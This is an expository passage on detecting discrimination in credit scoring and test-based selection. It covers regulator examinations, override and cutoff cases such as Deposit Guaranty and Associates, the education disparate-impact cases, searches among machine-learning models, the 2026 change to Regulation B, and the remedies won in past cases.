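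### How examiners chose which files to read

Federal Reserve examiners used statistics partly to decide where to look. *Anatomy of a Fair-Lending Exam* (Calem and Longhofer, 2000) describes how examiners began with the race data that mortgage lenders must report. A computer program compared each minority applicant with white applicants in the same market who had similar incomes and wanted the same type of loan for a similar amount.

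If the gap was large and statistically significant, the examiners collected details from 100 to 500 files, ideally including at least 100 from minority applicants. They did not go ahead if there were fewer than 10 rejected white applicants. They interviewed loan officers and read the lender's policies to learn which qualifications it considered. They then tried several versions of the regression, for instance with different definitions of a severe credit problem, to see which best explained the lender's decisions.

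The program next paired rejected applicants with approved ones who looked less qualified, and the examiners read both files. They did so even when the regression had found no effect of race, because a loan officer's handwritten note might contain evidence that was missing from the data. More often, it seems, the files cleared the lender. Calem and Longhofer examined a large mortgage lender at which minority applicants were about 50 per cent more likely to be refused than matched white applicants. They report that reading the files in such examinations will often explain the decision and indicate that race played no role.

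Examiners risk excusing too much at this stage, because few applications are perfect and an examiner who looks for a reason to refuse one will usually find it. They also have to check whether the lender approved white applicants with the same flaw.

Private plaintiffs usually have to start without the loan files. Cornerstone Research's *When Mortgage Data Can't Prove Discriminatory Lending* (2025) says they still base lawsuits on public mortgage data. The firm, a litigation consultancy, argues that someone must review the loan files by hand to confirm what the data appear to show.

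### Overrides at Deposit Guaranty

Deposit Guaranty, one of the largest banks in Mississippi, used a scorecard for about two-thirds of its home improvement loan applications, but its loan officers could override the result. Regulators call it a high-side override when a lender refuses an applicant who passed, and a low-side override when it accepts one who failed.

In January 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, began examining Deposit Guaranty's lending. It found that officers often departed from the scores, applied inconsistent criteria and kept poor records of their reasons. The OCC referred the case to the Justice Department, which filed a complaint and a settlement together in September 1999. According to the department's *Deposit Guaranty National Bank to Settle Allegations of Lending Discrimination* (1999), this was its first case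 about lending decisions based partly on a credit scoring system.

In its complaint, *United States of America v. Deposit Guaranty National Bank*, the Justice Department said that the bank refused 493 of 5,513 white applicants (8.9 per cent) and 830 of 2,597 Black applicants (32.0 per cent) between 1995 and 1997, a Black refusal rate 3.6 times the white rate. It alleged that Black applicants for scored loans were still "at least three times as likely" to be rejected after accounting for the other factors the bank used. The two figures are not directly comparable because the first includes loans the bank did not score, but together they suggest that qualifications explained only a small part of the gap.

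The phrase "three times as likely" is also ambiguous, because a logistic regression measures odds. For a white applicant with an 8.9 per cent chance of refusal, tripling the probability gives 27 per cent, while tripling the odds gives 23 per cent.

In the settlement agreement, the Justice Department alleged that the bank used high-side overrides more often against Black applicants than against similar white applicants, and low-side overrides less often in Black applicants' favour. The bank replied that the disparities had non-discriminatory reasons. Neither document gives the pass mark or the number of overrides for each group, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap the overrides caused.

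Overrides alone can create a gap between groups. In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 applicants have identical scores, and the pass mark is 60.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 60 or more (all accepted) | 600 | 600 |
| Scored 50 to 59 and accepted by override | 100 | 20 |
| Scored 50 to 59 and refused | 100 | 180 |
| Scored below 50 (all refused) | 200 | 200 |
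| **Total accepted** | **700 (70%)** | **620 (62%)** |

The scorecard alone would have accepted 60 per cent of each group. Applicant A from the first section, who scored 50, would have one chance in two of being approved by an override if white and one in ten if Black. Each override may have had a sensible reason, and no officer refused a Black applicant who had passed. An investigator would see the problem only by comparing the white and Black applicants who had narrowly failed.

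Lenders that did not use scores could produce the same pattern by making exceptions to their written standards. In a consent decree with Shawmut's mortgage company, the Justice Department alleged that the company had failed to guard against its exceptions leading to stricter standards for Black and Hispanic applicants.

### Two sets of pass marks at Associates

A lender can also treat people with the same score differently by setting different pass marks. Associates National Bank issued a credit card with Unocal, which had filling stations in California. From about November 1994, the bank offered application forms in Spanish as well as English, and kept the Spanish-language applications in a separate computer file under the code "Hispanic". The bank sorted applicants into five risk levels, each with its own pass mark.

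*United States of America v. Associates National Bank*, the Justice Department's complaint, alleges that in January 1996 the bank lowered the pass marks and raised the credit limits for the English-language file but not for the Spanish-language file. Until at least April 1997, two people with equally good credit records could therefore get different decisions depending on which form they filled in. The complaint doesn't give the pass marks. The Justice Department (1999) estimated that the bank had discriminated against about 1,800 Hispanic applicants. It also alleged that Spanish-language cardholders missed offers such as the option to skip a payment.

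According to American Banker's *Justice Sees Loan Bias In Associates' Card Business*, the bank's lawyers said the bank had originally made it easier to qualify through the Spanish-language programme to attract Hispanic customers. When the card grew too slowly, they said, the bank relaxed the standards for other applicants but left the Spanish-language programme unchanged. In American Banker's *U.S. Guidance Urged On Fair-Lending Law*, the lawyers called the resulting difference in terms inadvertent and said the bank had corrected it immediately.

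The government alleged that the discrimination was intentional. But as Skanderson and Ritter (2014) point out in *Fair Lending Analysis of Credit Cards*, a finding of disparate treatment does not require proof of prejudice. Even if the bank had only forgotten to update one file, it could still lack a legitimate reason for treating its applicants differently. The parties settled on 8 January 2001, the day the judge was due to hear the bank's request for a ruling without a trial.

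The difference was in the pass marks, so an investigator who checked only the points on the scorecard could have missed it. Applicants had even less chance of noticing. The OCC found the problem during a routine bank examination, according to Richardson's *United States v. Associates National Bank* (2014).

The law required bank regulators to refer specific and credible evidence of discrimination to the Justice Department. The department filed four credit discrimination suits in 1999, according to *The Attorney General's 1999 Annual Report to Congress* (Lee, 2000). The suits against Deposit Guaranty and Associates came from the OCC, and the Federal Trade Commission had developed the other two. The department was also investigating another lender's overrides and had reviewed several hundred of its files.

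### What the 1997 guidance told examiners to check

The OCC issued its guidance on scoring models, Bulletin 97-24 (*Credit Scoring Models*), on 20 May 1997, a few months after it began examining Deposit Guaranty. In it, the OCC reported that examiners had recently found banks overriding scores too often and using models on people or in places the models were not designed for. Some models also contained inputs that might discriminate.

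The bulletin divides overrides into three types according to the reason for them: a bank policy, information missing from the score (such as large deposits at the bank), or "gut feeling". It told banks to record the reasons, set limits on the number of overrides and check how the resulting loans performed. It also gave standard formulas, because banks had been calculating override rates in different ways:

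low-side override rate = applicants accepted below the pass mark ÷ all applicants below the pass mark

high-side override rate = applicants refused above the pass mark ÷ all applicants above the pass mark

In the invented example, the low-side rate is 25 per cent (100 out of 400) for white applicants and 5 per cent (20 out of 400) for Black applicants. An examiner needs the figures for each group because the combined rate of 15 per cent does not show this difference.

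Some banks let staff decide individually on applications within a band of scores, such as 190 to 210, and did not count any of those decisions as overrides, though these were the cases that mattered most. The OCC called this inappropriate and recommended using the top of the band as the pass mark when counting overrides. If the lender in the example called 50 to 59 a review band, it could report no overrides even though its staff had approved 120 people who would otherwise have failed.

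To look for discrimination, examiners could compare white applicants whom a bank had accepted by override with refused minority applicants who had scored about as well. They could also compare minority applicants whom the bank had refused despite a passing score with accepted white applicants. The bulletin warned that staff could also discriminate before the scoring, by helping only some applicants or by describing their credit records subjectively, which can bias the score that examiners use as a control.

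The OCC was less demanding about the scorecard itself. It would accept an input without further scrutiny if the input was statistically related to loan performance and had an understandable connection with creditworthiness. It also reasoned that if a bank relied only on scores, applicants with different scores were not in similar situations, so different decisions were not disparate treatment. But it warned banks against using separate scorecards for Spanish speakers, since language could stand in for national origin.

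A Federal Reserve committee warned in the Boston Fed's *Perspectives on Credit Scoring and Fair Lending* (2000) that a bank's scoring system may have a problem if the bank often needs to override its scores. Banning overrides in that case would leave staff unable to correct the system's mistakes. The committee recommended written rules for second reviews, including the lowest score that qualifies for one.

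### Checking human decisions about a learned model

An investigator can use these methods without being able to read the model. A log of what the model recommended and what the staff decided makes it possible to measure how human review changed the gap between groups:

change due to review = gap in final approvals − gap in the model's recommendations

In the invented example, the scorecard's gap was zero and the final gap was 8 points, so the staff added all 8. Staff review can also reduce a gap. If a learned model recommends accepting 65 per cent of white and 55 per cent of Black applicants, and staff raise these figures to 68 and 63, the gap falls from 10 points to 5. The smaller gap doesn't prove that the staff chose well, and the lender would still have to check whether the applicants they accepted against the model's recommendation repaid their loans.

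Regression also works on a learned model's decisions, but including the model's score as a qualification tests only whether staff treat people with the same score differently. If the score is biased, it becomes a tainted control, and staff who follow it exactly will appear fair, so the investigator also needs to test the model separately.

An ordinary regression may be a poor test of the model because it usually ignores combinations of inputs. If the model marks down only applicants who have both high debt and a short credit history, and Black applicants more often have both, the regression may wrongly attribute part of the effect to race. But investigators can rerun the model after changing details in an application, which they could not do with Decatur's loan officers.

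Matching files becomes harder with hundreds of inputs, since few applicants will be alike on all of them. It makes sense to concentrate on borderline cases. Skanderson and Ritter describe card issuers that automatically accept the strongest applicants and refuse the weakest, leaving people to decide the rest. Differences in treatment also affect borderline applicants more. With c at −1.1, an applicant who would have a 99 per cent chance of approval if white has a 97 per cent chance if Black, but one who would have a 50 per cent chance if white has only a 25 per cent chance if Black.

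A log with few overrides is hard to interpret, because staff may agree with the model or may accept whatever it recommends. A lender could tell which by having staff record a provisional decision before they see the model's recommendation. The log should also record the pass mark and the version of the model in use, since a change like the one at Associates may affect only some applicants.

The OCC withdrew the 1997 guidance on 17 April 2026, when it and two other federal agencies issued new guidance on models. The OCC's announcement, *Model Risk Management* (2026), mentions neither overrides nor fair lending. The new guidance is not enforceable and does not cover generative AI or AI agents, so it would not apply to a language model that decided which applicants just below the cutoff to approve. The discrimination laws would still apply, but Cornerstone Research reports that federal regulators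 have cut back their fair-lending enforcement, and the private plaintiffs who still sue do not have access to a bank's override log when they begin a case.

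## Whether accurate prediction justifies unequal results

A lender or a school can apply one rule to everyone, with no overrides and no forbidden inputs, and still accept far fewer people from one group. Under the disparate impact test, the rule may be lawful if the organisation can justify it and nobody can show that another rule would work about as well with a smaller gap. Early credit cases rarely reached the question of justification, because plaintiffs such as Cherry failed to prove the unequal effect. The fullest answers come from education cases, in which two federal judges applied every step of the test.

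### The three steps and who must prove them

Education cases follow the same three steps as the effects test in credit law: unequal effect, justification and less discriminatory alternative. But a school must show "educational necessity" instead of business necessity.

Judges have disagreed about how much the organisation must prove at the second step. In February 1989, Judge John Walker required New York State to prove that its scholarship rule was justified. Four months later, the Supreme Court held in *Wards Cove v. Atonio* that an employer need only produce evidence of a justification, and that the plaintiff must then prove it inadequate. Congress reversed this for employment in 1991, but Judge Ronald Buckwalter still applied the lighter standard to a college sports rule in 1999. The choice of standard decides the outcome when the evidence is evenly balanced, because the side with the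 burden of proof then loses.

### What a sound credit score has to show

Lenders usually justify a score by saying that it predicts repayment. Regulation B's standard for such claims, which also determines which systems may score age, is that a system be "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The system must use recent data and accepted statistical methods, and it must serve the lender's legitimate business interests, such as limiting bad debts and operating costs. The builder must validate the system, and the lender must periodically revalidate it and adjust it to keep its predictive power.

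To validate a scorecard, a builder typically holds back some past files, scores them and checks that defaults become rarer as scores rise. The lender later repeats the check on newer loans. If borrowers who scored 60 to 69 now default as often as those who scored 70 to 79, the score no longer distinguishes the two groups. A lender may buy a scorecard but must validate it on its own customers once it has enough of them.

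A scorecard copied from loan officers' past decisions would probably fail the standard, because it predicts whom the officers would have accepted. But none of the standard's conditions concerns differences between groups, so the score in Calvin Bradford's example from the first section could well have met it, although it turned away thousands of minority applicants who would have repaid. Until July 2026, the official commentary on Regulation B warned that neutral factors in a sound system could still be challenged under the effects test.

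A system can also predict well overall but badly for one group. The standard doesn't establish where the pass mark should be or whether a different system would predict equally well. All of these problems came up in the education cases.

### Sharif: a test used for the wrong purpose

New York gave school leavers 25,000 Regents scholarships of $250 a year and 1,000 Empire State scholarships of $2,000 a year. In 1977 the legislature stopped paying for the state's own scholarship exam. The education department replaced it with the SAT, a national college entrance test, mainly because more pupils took it than any other.

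In 1988 boys scored an average of 56 points higher than girls on the SAT, and at least 30 points of the difference remained after statisticians accounted for factors such as ethnicity, parents' education and choice of classes. New York tried giving equal weight to SAT scores and school grades for pupils graduating that year, but the legislature let the experiment lapse. Ten pupils and two organisations then sued under Title IX, the law against sex discrimination in federally funded education. The court's opinion in *Sharif by Salahuddin v. New York State Educ. Dept*. (Walker, 1989) includes the results of the experiment.

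| Scholarship | Boys' share in 1987 (SAT only) | Boys' share in 1988 (SAT and grades) |
|---|---|---|
| Empire State | 72% | 62% |
| Regents | 57% | 51% |

Girls were about 53 per cent of the applicants. A boy was about 2.9 times as likely as a girl to win an Empire State scholarship in 1987, and 1.8 times as likely in 1988. For the Regents scholarships, the ratio fell from 1.5 to 1.2.

The state's justification failed because it accepted that the scholarships rewarded achievement in high school, whereas the SAT's makers had designed and validated the test to predict college grades. The test covered only English and maths, which made up about a fifth of a pupil's studies. The state also conceded that grades were the better measure, and girls' grades averaged 85, compared with 84.4 for boys. Walker found not even a "reasonable relationship" between the test and the scholarships' purpose. By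 the same reasoning, a lender that had validated a score against loan defaults could not rely on that evidence to justify using the score to choose employees.

The SAT was also less accurate for its proper purpose, predicting first-year college grades, than its overall record suggested. When statisticians fitted one formula to men and women together, it underestimated women's grades and overestimated men's. For example, if equal numbers of men and women score 1,000, and the women later average 2.9 in their first year and the men 2.7, the formula predicts 2.8 for all of them. It can still rank women correctly against other women, and men against other men, so checking the rankings within each group would not reveal the error. Adding sex to the formula would correct it, but would also mean using a protected characteristic to predict applicants' grades.

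New York objected that schools graded differently, that grades could be inflated and that pupils might avoid hard courses. During the experiment, some schools had given extra weight to grades in harder courses and others had not, and administrators accused one another of cheating. Walker replied that the SAT, used alongside grades, could help correct for differences between schools. The state could also issue clear instructions and require schools to certify their figures. New York had combined grades with SAT scores the year before, and almost every other state with merit scholarships used grades, so it was hard for New York to argue that this alternative was unworkable.

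On 7 February 1989 Walker ordered the state to stop relying on the SAT alone. He issued a preliminary injunction, without a full trial, after finding that the plaintiffs were likely to win. He did not require equal numbers of male and female winners. With grades included, boys still won 62 per cent of the most valuable awards.

### The PSAT: changing what a test measures

The PSAT is a preliminary version of the SAT, and its scores alone decided who became a semifinalist for the National Merit Scholarships. In 1994 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint with the federal Education Department on behalf of FairTest, a group critical of standardised tests. According to Education Week, the complaint said that boys were about 45 per cent of PSAT takers but 60 per cent of semifinalists. FairTest estimated the second figure because the scholarship corporation did not publish results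 by sex, but a corporation spokeswoman did not dispute the estimate.

The College Board and the Educational Testing Service, which ran the test, denied that it was biased. They settled in 1996, before the department decided whether they had broken the law, and agreed to add a multiple-choice writing test the following year. *For Girls, Writing's on the Wall in New PSAT Exam* (Manzo, 1998) reports the first results. The last row of the table applies the old formula, which counted the verbal score twice, to the new scores.

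| Section | Girls' average | Boys' average | Boys' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 48.7 | 48.9 | 0.2 |
| Maths | 47.6 | 50.9 | 3.3 |
| Writing | 49.8 | 49.0 | −0.8 |
| **Total under the new formula** | **146.1** | **148.8** | **2.7** |
| Total under the old formula | 145.0 | 148.7 | 3.7 |

The gap fell by 1.8 points, from 4.5 the year before to 2.7. It would have fallen to 3.7 even under the old formula, perhaps because different pupils took the test or the questions had changed. Replacing the second count of the verbal score with writing accounts for only 1 point of the drop, though FairTest's *PSAT Revisions Further Narrow Gender Gap* credits the writing test with the whole 40 per cent reduction. The gap narrowed by another 26 per cent in the second year.

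Diane Ravitch, a former assistant education secretary, accused the test's sponsors of rigging the results to pacify their critics. Her objection applies to any alternative chosen because of its effect on a group. But the old formula was also a choice, and counting verbal skills twice while ignoring writing was not obviously a more neutral way to measure academic ability. The College Board said it had already planned to add a writing test by 1999.

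### Cureton: a valid test with an unexplained pass mark

Tai Kwan Cureton and Leatrice Shaw finished 27th and fifth in their high school classes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NCAA Eligibility Issue in Turmoil*. The NCAA, which governs American college sport, still ruled them ineligible to compete in their first year of college because of their test scores. In 1997 they sued under Title VI, the law against race discrimination in federally funded programmes.

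The NCAA used a sliding scale called Proposition 16. Athletes with an average grade of 2.0 needed 1010 on the SAT to compete in their first year. Better grades could make up for a lower score, but no athlete who scored below 820 could compete that year.

The NCAA's own figures, quoted by Buckwalter (1999) in *Cureton vs. NCAA*, showed that 26.6 per cent of Black athletes and 6.4 per cent of white athletes failed to meet the standard in 1996, compared with 21.4 and 4.2 per cent in 1997. A federal guideline for employers generally treats a pass rate below four-fifths of the best group's as evidence of unequal effect. The Black pass rate was below that threshold in 1996, at 78 per cent of the white rate, but above it in 1997, at 82 per cent. Yet the Black failure rate rose from 4.2 to 5.1 times the white rate. Buckwalter did not treat four-fifths as a strict threshold and found the difference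 large enough to show an unequal effect.

The NCAA argued that Black athletes had benefited overall, because more of those who qualified were graduating. Buckwalter replied that this did not compensate the people the rule had excluded. He accepted that raising graduation rates was a legitimate goal and that SAT scores were correlated with college grades (0.51 on average). But a correlation shows only that higher scores tend to go with better results, which would support a cutoff of 700 as well as one of 820. The NCAA's research consultant had written that 820 was "initially an arbitrary test-score cutoff point". Some athletes with scores between 720 and 810 did about as well in college as others who had qualified with low grades.

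The consultant had also described how to choose a cutoff by weighing the benefits of correct decisions against the costs of mistakes. In its simplest form, an organisation accepts an applicant if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

where p is the chance that the applicant succeeds, B is the benefit if they do and C is the cost if they fail. The lowest acceptable p is therefore C ÷ (B + C). A lender that makes $100 on a repaid loan and loses $900 on a default should accept anyone with at least a 90 per cent chance of repaying. If it makes $300 on a repaid loan, it should go down to 75 per cent. The score may be equally accurate in both cases, so its accuracy cannot by itself justify the pass mark.

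Buckwalter then considered three alternatives from an NCAA memorandum. The NCAA had projected their effects itself.

| Rule | Athletes who would graduate | Black athletes ineligible |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 16 (minimum SAT score of 820) | 61.8% | 19.4% |
| Minimum of 720 | 60.7% | 15.9% |
| Minimum of 600 | 60.0% | 15.7% |
| No minimum for scores or grades taken separately | 59.8% | 15.6% |

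Lowering the minimum to 720 achieves most of the reduction in Black ineligibility and reduces the graduation rate by 1.1 percentage points. Lowering it further reduces the graduation rate by almost as much again but makes little difference to ineligibility.

The graduation rate can also fall even when more athletes graduate. If 62 of 100 eligible athletes graduate, and a looser rule admits ten more of whom five graduate, the number of graduates rises to 67 but the rate falls to 61 per cent.

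The NCAA's lawyer argued that an alternative had to match Proposition 16's graduation rate, apart from differences too small to be statistically significant. Buckwalter required only comparable effectiveness. All three alternatives met his standard, because even the lowest projection was above the 58 per cent recorded under the previous rule. This is a generous reading of "equally effective", and in credit it could require a lender to accept more defaults than it has with its current score, as long as there were fewer than before it adopted the score.

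Buckwalter banned the rule on 8 March 1999, but the NCAA obtained a stay three weeks later. On 22 December a federal appeals court reversed Buckwalter's decision by two votes to one, according to The NCAA News' *Appeals court rules for NCAA in major initial-eligibility case* (2000). The court held that Title VI did not cover the eligibility rules, because the federal money at issue went to a separate youth sports programme and the colleges had not handed control of their teams to the NCAA. It did not consider whether the cutoff was justified.

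The NCAA nevertheless dropped the cutoff from August 2003, and an internal paper cited the risk of further lawsuits as one reason (Hofmann, 2002, *Passing on Test*). By then, athletes could no longer bring a case like Cureton's, because the Supreme Court had ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs cannot enforce Title VI's rules against unequal effects.

### Searching among learned models

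Walker had one alternative to consider and Buckwalter had a handful. A lender using machine learning can generate thousands, many of which may be about equally accurate. Suppose two models are each 90 per cent accurate on the same 10,000 applicants, so each makes 1,000 mistakes. If those mistakes fall on different applicants, the models give different results for 2,000 people. The lender may refuse far more Black applicants with one model than with the other. These differences arise because many inputs carry overlapping information, so models can rely on different inputs and predict about equally well.

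A lender can therefore train many models, discard the inaccurate ones and compare the gaps between groups in the remaining models. An invented example shows what the lender might find.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in acceptance rates | Gap among new applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (now in use) | 90.2% | 15 points | 15 points |
| B | 90.1% | 10 points | 13 points |
| C | 90.0% | 12 points | 12 points |
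| D | 88.0% | 5 points | 6 points |

Model B looks like the best alternative, but some of its advantage was luck and won't carry over to new applicants. Searching through more models makes a lucky result more likely. With 1,000 Black and 4,000 white applicants in the test, chance alone typically moves the measured gap by nearly 2 points. If 100 models had the same true gap and independent measurement errors, the one that tested best would appear about 4.4 points better than it was. The overstatement is usually smaller because measurement errors tend to be related when models are tested on the same applicants, but the lender still needs a fresh sample to measure the chosen model's gap.

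*Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a more systematic search method, which either finds a less discriminatory model that meets set limits on errors or proves that none exists. The proof covers only linear models, which add up weighted inputs as a scorecard does, so a more complex model might still be less discriminatory within the same limits.

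Agreeing on what counts as equal accuracy is harder. If a fairer model raises defaults from 3.0 to 3.1 per cent on 100,000 loans, and each default costs $6,000, the lender loses an extra $600,000, or $6 per loan. The test the NCAA's lawyer proposed would not settle whether that is too much, because a costly difference may not be statistically significant in a small sample, while a trivial one will be in a large enough sample. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) conclude in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that no purely numerical definition is adequate and that the law has to rely on a judgment of what is reasonable. They also find that the search for alternatives faces mathematical and computational limits, but regard these limits as weak.

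Training another model may take little work compared with checking it. The lender has to validate each serious candidate, make sure it can explain refusals, and estimate applicants' race to measure the gap in results between groups. It may also hesitate to search for a fairer model, because one that it finds and rejects could become evidence against it. A plaintiff has a strong reason to search but usually lacks the data. A lender that picks a model for its racial results may also face a legal version of Ravitch's objection, an accusation of disparate treatment, even if the model scores every applicant without regard to race.

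### American law since July 2026

Lenders now have less legal reason to search. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule published on 22 April and in force since 21 July, removed the effects test from the regulation. The agency holds that the credit statute does not authorise disparate impact claims. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), this was the first time in nearly 50 years that the regulators responsible for Regulation B had taken that view. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

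The CFPB's main argument is based on the wording of the credit statute, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The agency concluded that this phrase does not refer to an action's effects, as KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) explains. The agency also pointed out that the Supreme Court has not allowed disparate impact claims under every discrimination law, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026). The Court has allowed them under employment and housing laws, partly because those laws, unlike the credit statute, contain phrases about effects, such as "otherwise adversely affect".

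The best argument for an effects test is historical. The Senate committee's report on the 1976 amendments, the Federal Reserve's version of Regulation B and the judge in *Cherry* all supported one. But a committee report is weaker evidence of what a law means than the words Congress passed.

*FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims. On 29 October, the National Urban League (a civil rights group) and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts. It was the second suit over the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

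*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers, the old regulation reduced discrimination, but discrimination persists "in new and disguised ways" in financial products that use AI. The suit also challenges new limits on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups and a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying. The old ban, for example, stopped lenders from avoiding Black communities when they opened branches or advertised.

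Courts do not have to accept the CFPB's reading, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. A borrower who is refused credit can therefore still bring a claim under the effects test and ask a court to disagree with the rule, though without the regulation's support.

Disparate treatment remains illegal, including the deliberate use of a proxy to exclude a group. This ban is of limited help with a learned model, because its builder may not know which inputs act as proxies. The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims over home loans, because the Supreme Court recognised them in 2015 and an agency cannot overrule the Court.

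The CFPB's rule also leaves state discrimination laws in place. New Jersey's civil rights rules apply a disparate impact test to credit, and Colorado's law on insurers' data and models still covers unequal effects. A national lender may therefore have to justify its model's unequal results to a car buyer in New Jersey or a home buyer anywhere, but federal regulators no longer ask it to justify them for other car loans.

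## What the remedies required and what they changed

An organisation that loses or settles a discrimination case may have to change its system, pay a penalty, compensate people or reconsider those it turned away. A penalty may deter other lenders, but it does not compensate the applicants who were refused, and a corrected scorecard helps only people who apply later.

In one of the table's nine cases, the Commission for Racial Equality made a formal finding against St George's. The other eight organisations settled before any court ruled on whether they had discriminated.

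| Case | Outcome | Money | Relief for people already affected | Change to the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery Ward, 1979 | Consent decree | $175,000 penalty | Proper refusal letters | No ZIP codes or similar factors |
| Amoco, 1980 | Settlement | $200,000 penalty | Cards for qualified people it had refused | No ZIP codes |
| Georgia Telco, 1980 | Settlement | $10,000 penalty | None reported | No refusals because of maternity leave |
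| St George's, 1988 | Official finding | None reported | Places for three past applicants | Program scrapped |
| Ford Credit, 1999 | Consent decree | $650,000 | Payments to applicants who claimed | Equal treatment of unmarried couples' income |
| American General, 2000 | Settlement | $213.5 million | Compensation for policyholders | End of race-based premiums |
| Associates, 2001 | Consent decree | $1.5 million | Payments to Hispanic applicants | Ban on further discrimination |
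| Allstate, 2007 | Settlement | Payments to customers | Same payments | Revised scoring formula |
| Earnest, 2025 | Settlement | $2.5 million to the state | None required | Banned inputs, yearly tests |

### Penalties, payments and second chances

The Montgomery Ward decree covered more than ZIP codes because a lender that gives up one measure of location can easily switch to another. Georgia Telco had to tell its members that it would now count maternity pay as income, according to the Federal Trade Commission (1980). The notice could reach women who had never applied because they expected to be refused.

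The penalties were small for companies of this size. The Christian Science Monitor reported that 30,000 to 50,000 people refused by Amoco might become eligible for a card, so the company's $200,000 penalty comes to between $4 and $7 per person. None of them received a share, because civil penalties go to the government. The offer of a card was worth more to them, but there seems to be no published count of how many got one.

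By the 1990s some settlements paid the people affected. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission announced that Ford Credit, the car maker's finance company, had agreed to pay $650,000 to settle allegations that it combined the incomes of married couples who applied together but not those of unmarried couples. The sum also had to cover the cost of distributing the money, and applicants had to return a claim form to be paid. Earlier that year, the finance company Franklin Acceptance had paid an $800,000 civil penalty over similar allegations and alleged breaches of credit reporting law.

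Richardson reports that Associates set up a fund for Hispanic people who had applied for a card between late February 1996 and April 1997. If all of the roughly 1,800 people in the government's estimate had filed claims, each would have received about $830. Any money left over was to pay for consumer education in Hispanic communities. American General's settlement was far larger, but it covered 9.1 million policies and averaged less than $24 per policy.

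### Beneficial and the limits on damages

The Justice Department sought compensation for refused applicants as early as 1979, when it sued the finance company Beneficial for alleged discrimination by age and marital status. It wanted damages for people who were not parties to the suit, for their out-of-pocket losses, inconvenience, emotional harm and loss of civil rights. The credit statute let the Attorney General seek "such relief as may be appropriate, including injunctive relief". A federal judge in New Jersey had to decide whether that phrase covered damages in *United States v. Beneficial Corp* (Sarokin, 1980).

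Judge Sarokin decided that the statute did not let the Attorney General recover damages. He accepted that the word "including" implied something more than an injunction, but thought it could mean other corrective orders. Congress had expressly allowed damages in private lawsuits, with limits on punitive awards, but had not done so for the Attorney General. An appeals court had also read a similar clause in the Fair Housing Act as excluding damages, about five months before Congress passed the credit amendments of 1976. Sarokin considered back pay in employment cases different because it restores money that a worker should have received and is much easier to calculate than emotional harm.

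The government argued that refused applicants were unlikely to sue themselves, since their losses were small and hard to prove. The Department of Justice had told Congress in February 1980 that there had been almost no class actions under the statute. Sarokin replied that this might well be true, but that only Congress could decide what to do about it.

The limit on punitive damages made the problem worse. If one per cent of Beneficial's about four million yearly applicants had joined a class action and won, those 40,000 people would have received at most $12.50 each under the $500,000 limit, plus any losses they could prove.

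An appeals court upheld the decision without a published opinion, according to Nash's summary. The Justice Department could still ask a court to make a lender change its practices and perhaps reconsider past applicants. It could not get those applicants general damages under the credit statute.

The Federal Trade Commission had stronger powers. In *United States v. Landmark Financial Services* (Northrop, 1985), the government used them against a finance company that had allegedly treated elderly applicants worse, seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and compensation for consumers. Landmark objected that this circumvented the *Beneficial* ruling. The judge let the case continue because Congress had allowed the Commission to enforce the credit statute with all its usual powers.

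Twelve agencies enforced that statute, but only five could seek civil penalties and only the Federal Trade Commission could seek compensation for consumers. The Commission supervised finance companies, so it might win compensation in court for someone a finance company had refused. Someone refused by a bank for the same reason would have to sue the bank themselves.

Congress removed much of this difference in 1991 by letting the Attorney General seek "actual and punitive damages", according to amendment notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. The same law began requiring bank regulators to refer suspected patterns of discrimination to the Justice Department, which is how the department received the Associates case. The compensation fund in that case would have been harder to obtain under the law as Sarokin had read it.

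### What the Commission asked of St George's

The Commission for Racial Equality decided not to serve St George's with a non-discrimination notice, probably because there was little left to order the school to do. According to *A Blot on the Profession*, the school had already taken steps to prevent a repeat and begun trying to contact people who might have suffered.

The school offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected, which is very few if the program kept as many as 42 people a year from getting an offer. By 1988, many of those people had presumably started at another medical school or chosen another career, so an offer would have been of little use.

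The Commission addressed its recommendations to all medical schools. It said that staff who use a program to select students should find out what the program contains and be trained to recognise the risk of discrimination. It also said that nobody should have sole responsibility for any stage of selection. At St George's, Franglen had written the program and, by one account, also vouched for it.

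The Commission also recommended that the national application form ask about racial origin, which would let schools compare their applicants with their entrants.

### What happened to applicants afterwards

Younge reports that national admissions bodies began recording the race of all British applicants in 1990, at the Commission's request. In 1994, Black and Asian people made up just over 11 per cent of applicants to all university courses and just over 9 per cent of those accepted. If those shares are rounded to 11 and 9 per cent, Black and Asian applicants were accepted at about 80 per cent of the rate for other applicants. This comparison does not account for exam results or choice of course.

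McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995), in *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, examined 6,901 people who applied in 1990 to study medicine. After accounting for qualifications and other factors, such as how early people applied, they found that ethnic minority applicants were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted. Minority applicants did significantly worse at 12 of the 28 medical schools.

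A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which the researchers took as evidence of direct discrimination. This time human selectors, not a program, seemed to respond to surnames. They gave minority applicants less credit for the exam grades their teachers predicted. The disadvantage had shrunk since 1986, but the researchers still recommended removing names from application forms and choosing students after their exam results were known.

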